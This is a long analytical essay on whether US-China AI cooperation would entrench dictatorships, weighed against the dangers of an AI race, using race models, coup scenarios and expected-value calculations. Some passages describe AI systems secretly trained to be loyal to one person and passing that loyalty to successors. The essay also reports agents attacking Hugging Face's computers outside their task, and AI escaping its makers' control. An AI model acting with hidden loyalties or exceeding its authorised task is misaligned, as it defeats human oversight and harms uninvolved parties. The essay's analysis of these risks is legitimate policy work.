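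Both studies concern facial recognition, and their data end before language models became common. Newer tools can analyse what people write. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. Its makers advertised it as a way to inform Chinese authorities about protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run partly on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the authorities were using it, so the case is better evidence of what such tools can do than of how widely governments use them.

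### Coups in democracies

Elected governments also rely on people who can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

A president with AI systems that obey only him might order them to arrest members of parliament, which human officers would hesitate to do. An engineer could secretly make a military AI system loyal to himself, and if that system helped to design later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few officials might keep the best AI for planning and hacking to themselves and use it to outwit anyone who tried to stop them. In an interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025),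 Davidson also describes a slower route, in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances one at a time.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose political power without anyone plotting to take it. People would still vote, but politicians would depend on AI systems to write laws and explain them. Politicians would also lose less by ignoring voters who paid little tax and could no longer strike. In the most extreme version, institutions run by AI pursue their own survival, and politicians lose control too.

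Optimists usually point to Norway, which was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and which put the income into a fund now worth over $300,000 per inhabitant. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. It concludes that only a democracy is likely to escape the curse of AI. But oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's revenue, and the state still needs Norwegians to work and to serve in its army, so neither Norway nor any other country has yet shown that a democracy can last when its government does not need its people.

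Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers and AI projects to check their systems for hidden loyalties. Dictators have long divided their armed forces so that no general could take over alone, and they would have similar reasons to adopt these precautions. The precautions protect whoever is in office, so in a dictatorship they would make reform less likely.

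Countries that sign a treaty can't be sure who will govern their partners in the future either. A promise made to a democracy in 2027 may benefit an autocrat by 2035. The country that wins a race for AI would be an especially tempting target for a coup.

### Succession

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes soften when new leaders have lost faith in the system. Succession is also dangerous for the old leader. An ambitious heir may not want to wait, but without an heir, officials worry about their futures and start to plot.

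Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate his personality, and putting copies in every important post in the party, police and army. Seeing that Americans had better consumer goods would not make the copies lose faith in communism. But a close copy of Stalin would also share his paranoia and appetite for power, so the copies might purge one another. A ruler would be safer with systems built only to obey him, and they could keep applying his orders after his death.

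A ruler might also avoid dying of old age. Sandberg estimates that this would help dictators only a little, but he assumes that coups and revolts would stay as common as they are now. Longevity would help dictators far more if loyal AI also made it harder to remove them. A ruler who never aged but had a 5% chance of losing power each year would last 20 years on average. If loyal AI systems cut that chance to 0.5%, the average would rise to 200 years.

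Forethought adds that people may one day be able to lock in their own convictions so that no evidence can change them, and to choose the values of the minds that come after them. A dictator who could design citizens to sincerely support him would have little need for surveillance. All this is speculation about technology that doesn't exist, but any of these methods would make the disillusioned successors in Caplan's argument less likely.

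### Whether foreign pressure would matter more or less

People disagree about what this means for cooperation. Some argue that if a population can no longer resist its ruler, only foreign pressure remains, so democracies should refuse to bargain it away. Others reply that a ruler who doesn't fear his own people won't fear foreign criticism either, so democracies lose little by dropping that criticism in exchange for safety.

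Suppose pressure from within gives a dictatorship a 10% chance of becoming a democracy in the next decade, and foreign pressure raises this to 15%. Then suppose AI cuts the 10% to 1%. If foreign pressure works independently of domestic pressure, it still adds five percentage points, which is most of the new 6% total. If it works by making domestic opponents 50% more likely to succeed, it now raises the chance only from 1% to 1.5%.

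In most of the historical cases, foreign pressure seems to have worked through domestic opponents, such as Guatemala's army in 1993 or the dissidents who used the Helsinki Final Act. Such opponents would achieve little against a ruler with a loyal AI army. Bargaining with the ruler himself might still win the release of prisoners or permission for people to emigrate, as long as he wanted something from abroad, but such bargains have seldom threatened a ruler's hold on power.

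Once a ruler has automated his army and administration, democracies probably give up little by easing the pressure on him. This conclusion does not apply before then. People in China can still strike, protest and refuse orders, and foreign support helps them more now than it will if they lose that ability. Pressure before automation also matters more because a regime that survives until it can automate may last much longer. Suppose a regime would normally last another 30 years, but will last 300 if it is still in power 15 years from now. Saving it from collapse during those 15 years would then subject its people to centuries more of dictatorship.

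Even a temporary sovereignty guarantee could therefore have permanent effects. If democracies promised to stop helping Chinese dissidents for 15 years, and the Communist Party automated its army in the meantime, any help after the promise expired could come too late. But democracies currently give dissidents so little help that the promise might make only a small difference. Whether an agreement speeds up or delays rulers' automation may matter more.

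### What a limit on frontier AI would slow

An agreement to restrain the most capable AI would barely affect today's surveillance, because no plausible cap on frontier training would cover the systems it uses. The Chinese agencies studied in *AI-tocracy* bought their systems between 2013 and 2019. Among the few Chinese export deals with a known price, the median contract was worth $22.5 million.

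It wouldn't stop governments from reading private messages either. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people writes or says 2,000 words a day on the phone, and a small language model can read a million words for 15 cents. Reading everything would cost about $150 million a year, a tiny part of what China spends on public security. But if the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 1.4 million innocent people to check daily. The government would still need officers to deal with suspects, and AI can find suspects faster than officers can deal with them.

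Replacing the officers, and everyone else a ruler depends on, would require more capable AI.

| What a ruler needs | What could replace it | Likely effect of a cap on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Informers | Cameras, facial recognition, models that read messages | Almost none, because governments already have these tools |
| Soldiers and police | Autonomous drones and robots | Some delay, though simple weapons need little AI |
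| Officials | AI systems that decide cases and supervise staff | Some delay, though existing models can do part of the work |
| Workers and taxpayers | AGI and capable robots | A long delay, if the cap holds |

A cap would also weaken one motive for automation, the fear of falling behind a rival, but the wish to control people would remain. During a ten-year halt, China could install more cameras, connect its databases and train its police to use them, so the Party would probably be better prepared for protests at the end than at the start. But it would still need its people's work, taxes and obedience during those ten years.

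Deeper cooperation could instead reduce the pressure on rulers from within. A joint project might give China's government labour-replacing AI sooner than it could build it alone. An AGI-enforced treaty would require both governments to replace the soldiers and police officers who can now refuse orders.

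## What cooperation would prevent and what a race would lock in

The fear of falling behind hurries governments into automating their armies. It can also make them careless with a technology that nobody fully controls, and make attacking a rival look safer than waiting. Anyone who objects that cooperation protects dictatorships also has to consider the disasters it might prevent.

### Why racing makes AI less safe

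Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recounts that Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A simple mathematical model explains why rivals in an AI race might be no more careful than Boeing was, even though an AI disaster could also kill the people who caused it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Suppose there are two teams, one American and one Chinese. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended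 with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If the other team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose neither team knows how capable either of them is. They then choose the same level of safety, and each wins half the time. If the American team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

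- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2.

The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(2e). The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e.

| Chance of disaster | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 | e = 1 |
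|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| μ = 1 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| μ = 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is larger, capability matters more relative to dropping precautions.

A team can have a high enmity (e) without hating anyone. It only has to think that its rival would use a working AI badly. An American who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent dictatorship has a high e, and so does a Chinese official who expects an American victory to end the Communist Party. Each side's fear of the other's values makes a disaster more likely, even if the fear is justified.

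A sovereignty guarantee would lower e, the enmity term, for China's leaders. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the model can also be solved with different values. If μ is 1 and both teams have an e of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a guarantee cut China's e to 0.5 and left the American team's at 1, the chance would fall to about 28%. Both teams would take more precautions, because neither has to be as reckless when the other is more careful. The guarantee would therefore protect Americans too, even if it also gave a dictatorship the relief that critics object to.

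Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know exactly how capable they both are. The more capable team then always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the other team would gain nothing by being even more reckless. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity of the team behind. With a lead of 0.3 over a team whose enmity is 1, the leader can keep only 30% of full safety. It could keep 60% if it doubled its lead, or if the team behind feared its victory half as much.

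The race is more dangerous when the teams know their capabilities. With μ and e both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when both teams know them and 50% when neither does. So governments that exchange information about their AI systems without agreeing on limits could increase the risk.

Nobody has measured e or μ for any real government, and developers can't control safety through a single setting. Some safety research also makes products better, so precautions do not always slow development. The percentages are therefore illustrations, but the direction of the effects is plausible.

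### Attacking before the rival finishes

A country that expects to lose the race might prefer to stop it by force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the main assumption behind racing, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because the victim could retaliate. If an American superintelligence could find and disable China's nuclear missiles, China would lose that protection. Its leaders might therefore attack American data centres or chip factories before the superintelligence was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or a cyberattack, hoping to keep the war limited.

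Better security would not remove this danger. It could protect the American lead by keeping Chinese spies from copying the American system, but China would then be more tempted to use force. Secrecy might help, but a project this large would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and so many chips. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but the two countries would then be so close that neither would have time for safety.

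Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. The researchers who ran it thought a country in that position would probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty protected its autonomy once a rival had the most powerful AI. A sovereignty guarantee would offer that protection, but it would reassure the weaker country only if that country believed it.

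Real governments have been more cautious than players in a game, who risk nothing. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964 without being attacked. However, that bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States, and a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have much more to fear.

### Technologies that let a few people kill millions

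Great powers might need to cooperate even if they fully trusted each other. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research. If anyone could make such a bomb at home, a few murderous people in each country would be enough to destroy its cities.

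Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly breaking the law, and governments can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that some would use a terrible weapon even if it harmed them too. Bostrom argues only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false.

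Because changing everyone's motives is hard, a vulnerable world would need much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review it. He admits that such surveillance could help a despot. He also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Caplan and Somin describe much the same danger.

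AI could itself be a black ball, or it could help someone find one, such as a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. A restraint agreement might prevent this for a while without watching ordinary people, because only a few organisations can train the most capable systems. But training takes fewer resources over time. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 advanced chips today and that number halved every year, it would need only about 100 after ten years. Inspectors who began with a few dozen huge data centres would then have to keep track of anyone with a room full of computers.

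This supports part of the entrenchment argument, because an agreement that starts by limiting governments may end up requiring surveillance of everyone. But a country outside any agreement faces the same threat, and its government may respond with the same surveillance. A restraint agreement could at least give countries time to develop defences, such as vaccines and air filters, that make some of this surveillance unnecessary.

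### The case for a democratic lead

Many people accept that a race is dangerous but conclude that democracies should stay ahead. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would be so useful that somebody will build it.
2. Whoever has it first could dominate everyone else by force.
3. An authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad.
4. A democracy with a large lead could slow down when the work became dangerous, and still finish first.
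5. It could then set the terms of peace and offer other countries a share of the benefits.

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons and wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to get safety right.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, described a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the same equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, even its worst adversaries might prefer the same bargain to fighting.

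This plan addresses both parts of the old objection to cooperation. Democracies that set the terms would not have to give up rights protections to get an authoritarian government to sign. They would also keep pressure on that government by competing with it and, if Caplan is right, disillusion the next generation of Chinese officials. The promise to go slowly once ahead is consistent with the model of two teams that know each other's capabilities, in which a longer lead lets the winner take more precautions. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the American lead would provide more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

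Amodei added limits in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda aimed at a democracy's own population. But he wants intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

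Reading that would almost certainly make a Chinese leader fear an American victory more. In 2024, Amodei had called the outcome he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, the event Xi Jinping most wants to avoid repeating in China. In the two-team model, the leading team gains no safety from doubling its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 if it also doubles the other side's enmity from 0.5 to 1. Chip controls and talk of regime change could therefore cancel out much of the caution that a longer lead is supposed to allow.

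### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the leaders to slow down too. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the agents' task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

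Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argues that today's models offer plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them almost like employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

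Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong China could "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore thinks democracies can delay development only by the length of their lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead would be gone after 16 months, and the Americans would have gained eight months for safety research. To gain two years, they would need a lead of two years or an agreement that slowed China as well.

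Amodei sketches four levels of such an agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause, which he considers unlikely, as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports. In between is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He compares it to the limits on missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s. Satellites could count those missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

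Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The New Indian Express compares this with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. That outcome ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, telling Beijing about accidents might do more than tightening export controls. But chip controls could still lengthen the lead, and fear alone might not persuade a government that thinks it can control what it builds.

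Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also conceded that a company working at the frontier speeds up everyone else, even if it hopes to raise their standards. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that working at the frontier draws others into a race towards superintelligence, and that the standards Anthropic is trying to spread are far too low to make up for it.

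### Whether anyone would want to win

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's first plan within weeks in an essay called "The Hopium Wars" (October 2024). He argued that nobody would win a race to AGI, because nobody knows how to control it. He proposed that the United States and China each forbid their own companies to build AI they can't control, while continuing to develop controllable tools. Each would do this out of self-interest, since losing control of an AI system would be a disaster for the country that built it.

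This works only if both governments think the danger is large. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. Americans who think a Chinese victory is much less bad than extinction should accept a weaker agreement.

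Racing might still be unavoidable if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

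With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. But this threshold depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. If that value were 8 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 33% confident in its rival, and at 9.5 it would need to be more than 67% confident. Above 10, it should race even if it is certain that the rival won't. The value is low in their example because they expect a lone racer to risk war, losing control of the AI or losing its own democracy. Amodei argues that careful developers can make the risk of losing control very small, which would raise the value.

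In "Against racing to AGI" (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would completely dominate the losers, so the prize may be smaller than racers imagine. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with threats against anyone who races, could bring most of the benefits with much less danger. If they are right about dominance, a Chinese lead would also be less dangerous, which weakens the main reason for staying ahead. Defenders of a democratic lead could answer that China would not need complete dominance to take Taiwan or intimidate its neighbours. Threats against racers also carry some of the risk of war that they are meant to prevent.

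Bauschard questions what "leading" means, since one country might have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers. He also notes that Amodei expects AI to escape its makers' control in one part of his essay and to obey the Chinese state in another. Amodei can reply that he doesn't know which will happen and has to prepare for both. It is harder to answer Bauschard's warning that Beijing could see the American lead growing and act against Taiwan before it loses the chance.

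Amodei's language may also make his third step harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). Falcucci cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. But governments have signed agreements with enemies they insulted. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and four years later signed a treaty with it to destroy a class of nuclear missiles.

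### What a race could lock in

A race to superintelligence may not leave the future open for long. Critics of cooperation often compare a permanent treaty with a future in which countries continue to compete and learn, but a race could give one country unmatched power. That country could then use the methods of an AGI-enforced treaty without other countries' agreement. It could preserve its constitution in AI systems, police the world with them and stop other countries from building their own.

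A treaty between two rivals at least reflects both sides' values, and each can refuse a clause it finds intolerable, while the losers of a race can't refuse anything. If China won, nobody would be strong enough to make it keep a promise about other countries' freedom. If the United States won, it might share power, as Amodei hoped in 2024, but the rest of the world would have to trust every later government that inherited that power. A democracy that won such power in 1900 would probably have used it to preserve colonial rule.

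Even if the United States won the race, it might not remain a democracy, because the few people who controlled the AI system could use it to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes this more likely because the work has to be fast and secret, which leaves Congress, the courts and the public little time to set rules. According to The Decoder, Amodei also worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

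A longer lead would leave more time for democratic control, but it would also give the project's leaders less to fear from abroad and so less need to share power at home. Unless the rules are in place before the project succeeds, its leaders will decide how much of the lead to use to make themselves accountable.

The winner could also be an AI system that nobody controls, in which case the values locked in would be ones that no government had chosen. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger is greatest under the same conditions that make racing attractive. A country would get a decisive advantage only if AI improved very rapidly, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But if AI improved that rapidly, methods of control that worked on last month's system might fail on this month's.

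Advocates and critics of racing both tend to invoke decisive advantage only when it helps their case. An American who says the United States must win because the winner will rule the world can't also dismiss the fear that a few Americans will rule it. Someone who thinks AI will spread too widely for anyone to dominate should worry less about either Beijing or Washington winning the race.

Permanent competition would be the greater worry in that case. Suppose both countries build superintelligence and neither can disarm the other. Each lets AI systems make more of its military decisions, because waiting for human approval would be too slow, and neither dares to stop alone. At first, the two presidents could end the competition by agreement, but this would become harder as other countries and companies got the same systems. In the model with μ and e both at 1 and no information about capabilities,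 the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

Distance could eventually make the competition impossible to stop. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so nobody on Earth could quickly detect or prevent violations of an agreement by settlers there. If settlers left before governments had agreed on any limits, those who expanded fastest might shape most of the future. This would be a version of what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. It would count as lock-in if nearly all such competitions ended with the same few ways of life, even though no ruler had chosen them.

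Early on, competition is still easier to correct than one side's victory or an AGI-enforced treaty. Rivals have often made peace after decades of hostility, and a stalemate leaves several governments able to try different approaches. Someone who fears entrenchment above all could therefore prefer a stalemate to a treaty, as long as the rivals avoided war and didn't hand control to AI systems they couldn't switch off. The rivals would also have to stop competing before competition eroded the values the stalemate was supposed to protect.

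### How the two governments justify themselves

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. A day later Donald Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". He said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

If American leaders believe this, they place a high value on racing without an agreement, and an agreement would need strict verification to be worth signing. But they may also say it to win votes or gain leverage in negotiations. The same administration set up a dialogue with China on AI that autumn, which would make little sense if it cared only about winning.

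China's government presents itself as the more willing partner. It argues for cooperation on the grounds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and Xi asked for coordination on safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen. But Chinese state media reject an agreement that would keep China behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times as writing that Amodei wanted "to curb China's Al development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

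That is also a fear of entrenchment. American critics worry that a treaty would make Communist rule permanent, while China's Global Times warns that it would make American dominance permanent. A cap that kept both countries at their current levels would confirm the Chinese fear, and one that let China catch up would eliminate the lead that Amodei wants the United States to use for safety work. American negotiators could offer China advanced chips, a share of the benefits or a sovereignty guarantee in return for staying behind. Amodei opposes offering the chips, and critics of cooperation object most to the guarantee.

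## Weighing a lower risk of catastrophe against worse values

A sovereignty guarantee could make an AI disaster less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) offers a simple model for comparing such effects, in which the expected value of the long-run future is roughly S × F. S ("surviving") is the chance that the world avoids an existential catastrophe this century, an event that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. F ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if the world avoids such a catastrophe.

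Extinction has a value of 0 on this scale, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach has a value of 1. A future full of suffering can fall below 0. The model leaves out everything that happens before 2100, because Forethought assumes that nearly all the value at stake comes later. Forethought also assumes that nothing people do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries.

Cooperation is worth it if it raises S times F, the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical case where cooperation would lower that product. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable.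 If F would otherwise be 1, the product falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The paper uses the case to argue against Nick Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because someone who followed it strictly would choose the world government. If the risk of extinction were 10%, that choice would be right, because the product would rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

### An example with invented numbers

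Suppose an AI agreement would raise S from 0.80 to 0.90, and a world that survives gets either a good future worth 0.5 or a bad lock-in worth 0. Without the agreement, the chance of a bad lock-in is 10%, so F is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and S × F is 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. With the agreement, S × F would also be 0.36 if the chance of a bad lock-in were 20%, because F would fall to 0.40. The agreement is therefore worth signing if the chance of a bad lock-in stays below 20%, which is double the chance without it.

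Strictly, Forethought would count a permanent dictatorship worth 0 as an existential catastrophe, so the chance of one would lower S instead of F. The expected value is the same either way, and keeping dictatorship in F makes the agreement's downside easier to see.

The break-even chance depends heavily on how bad the lock-in would be.

| The bad lock-in | Its value | Break-even chance with the agreement |
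|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the world loses all its value, and the rest has a good future | 0.4 | 64% |
| The whole world is no better than extinct | 0 | 20% |
| The whole world is as bad as a good future is good | −0.5 | 14.4% |
| The same, with suffering given 4 times the weight of happiness | −2 | 11.1% |
| The same, with suffering given 10 times the weight | −5 | 9.9% |

A guarantee that protects only the Chinese government belongs near the top of the table, because about a sixth of the world's people live in China. Critics who talk about world government are usually thinking of the lower rows. Much of the disagreement about an AI treaty could come from people thinking of different rows.

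The last two rows use weights from *Better Futures*, where MacAskill (2025) estimates in draft work that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. At 10 times, F is slightly below zero even without the agreement, so survival is on average worse than extinction, and an agreement that only made survival more likely would do harm. But this result depends on a 10% chance of a future as full of suffering as a good one is full of happiness. Most people in today's authoritarian states seem to find their lives worth living, so permanent authoritarian rule would not necessarily be that bad.

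The example so far assumes that the agreement is the main source of lock-in. Now suppose that a race carries a 20% chance of bad lock-in, because the winner could dominate everyone else, while the agreement carries a 15% chance. If a bad lock-in is worth 0, the race scores 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 and the agreement 0.90 × 0.425 = 0.38. The agreement makes the world safer and freer, and the worse a bad lock-in would be, the stronger the case for the agreement. A critic therefore has to show that an agreement is more likely to entrench bad values than the race it replaces. The race's risk includes the slow erosion of values through competition that Assadi describes.

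The break-even chance also depends on how much safety the agreement adds. If the agreement raised S only from 0.80 to 0.81, the break-even chance in the original example would fall from 20% to 11.1%. The worst agreement would therefore combine a weak limit on AI with a strong guarantee for rulers.

Some people doubt that cooperation would raise S. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government, as Bostrom suggests for a world threatened by its own inventions, would probably increase existential risk overall. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, predicts that it would reduce most of the large risks, because the danger of nuclear war would fade and workable rules for AI and synthetic biology would at least become conceivable. Its one important exception is the risk of a stable global tyranny, which it counts as an existential catastrophe in itself.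 Both essays concern world government, so they are weak evidence about a treaty that leaves its parties independent.

### Published estimates

Caplan's 5% estimate of the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government was a personal judgement, and he admitted on Econlib that it involved guesswork. In further estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes in a note, he puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one.

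These figures are much more useful than the 5%, because they separate world government from ordinary cooperation. Suppose S is 0.80 and a totalitarian world is worth 0. A world government with a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian would not be worth having even if it prevented every other catastrophe, because 1 × 0.75 is less than 0.80 × 0.999. A treaty that left every country independent would be worth having if it made catastrophe even slightly less likely, so the best-known modern critic's numbers, taken at face value, support a restraint agreement.

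They are not quite that favourable, however. Caplan's 25% covers worlds in which a totalitarian power conquered everyone, so it may overstate the danger of a government that countries formed by consent. An AGI-enforced treaty could leave the number of countries unchanged while removing their ability to act independently, so 0.1% may be far too low for such a treaty. A regime that lasted a thousand years would be a horror, but it would take up so little of a future lasting millions of years that it would hardly change S × F.

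80,000 Hours reached its own estimate by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible in roughly the next century
- a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3%. The last number is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. An agreement that discouraged other countries from resisting could raise that number, but even doubling it would only bring the total to about 0.6%. The calculation is less suited to a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, because that regime may not need an advantage over its rivals.

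On the other side of the comparison, Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, and that the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims is about one in ten. He repeated the estimate of roughly one in six in a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*. These are personal judgements too, and Ord meant them to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after all his research. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling but that the risk of nuclear war had risen, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

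Ord's one in six assumes that humanity takes serious steps against these dangers. He thought the risk would be about twice as high if it didn't, so S would be about 0.67 without those steps and 0.83 with them. If cooperation between governments were responsible for the whole difference, it would be worth a fall in F of up to 20%. Research and domestic laws would account for some of the difference, so the real limit must be lower.

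MacAskill thinks S is above 80% but F is below 10%, because even a future that seems wonderful by today's standards could fall far short of the best one possible. A low F does not change the original break-even point, because if a good future were worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, both sides of the comparison would shrink equally. The agreement could still be worth making with up to a 20% chance of bad lock-in. But a low F leaves far more room for improvement. On MacAskill's illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe. An agreement that gave people time to think could therefore do as much good by improving the future as by making catastrophe less likely.

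MacAskill also expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Cutting the variance by a third means that events by 2100 might move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. He thinks more than half of the fall would come from something other than extinction or AI taking control.

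He bases this estimate on several judgements. Forethought cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill thinks AGI would probably concentrate power, give rulers the means and a reason to entrench themselves, and allow people to settle space, where the first owners might keep what they claim. If he is right, decisions this century about who holds power could matter enormously. His estimate does not show whether cooperation or rivalry would lead to better decisions.

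### The worlds that an agreement saves

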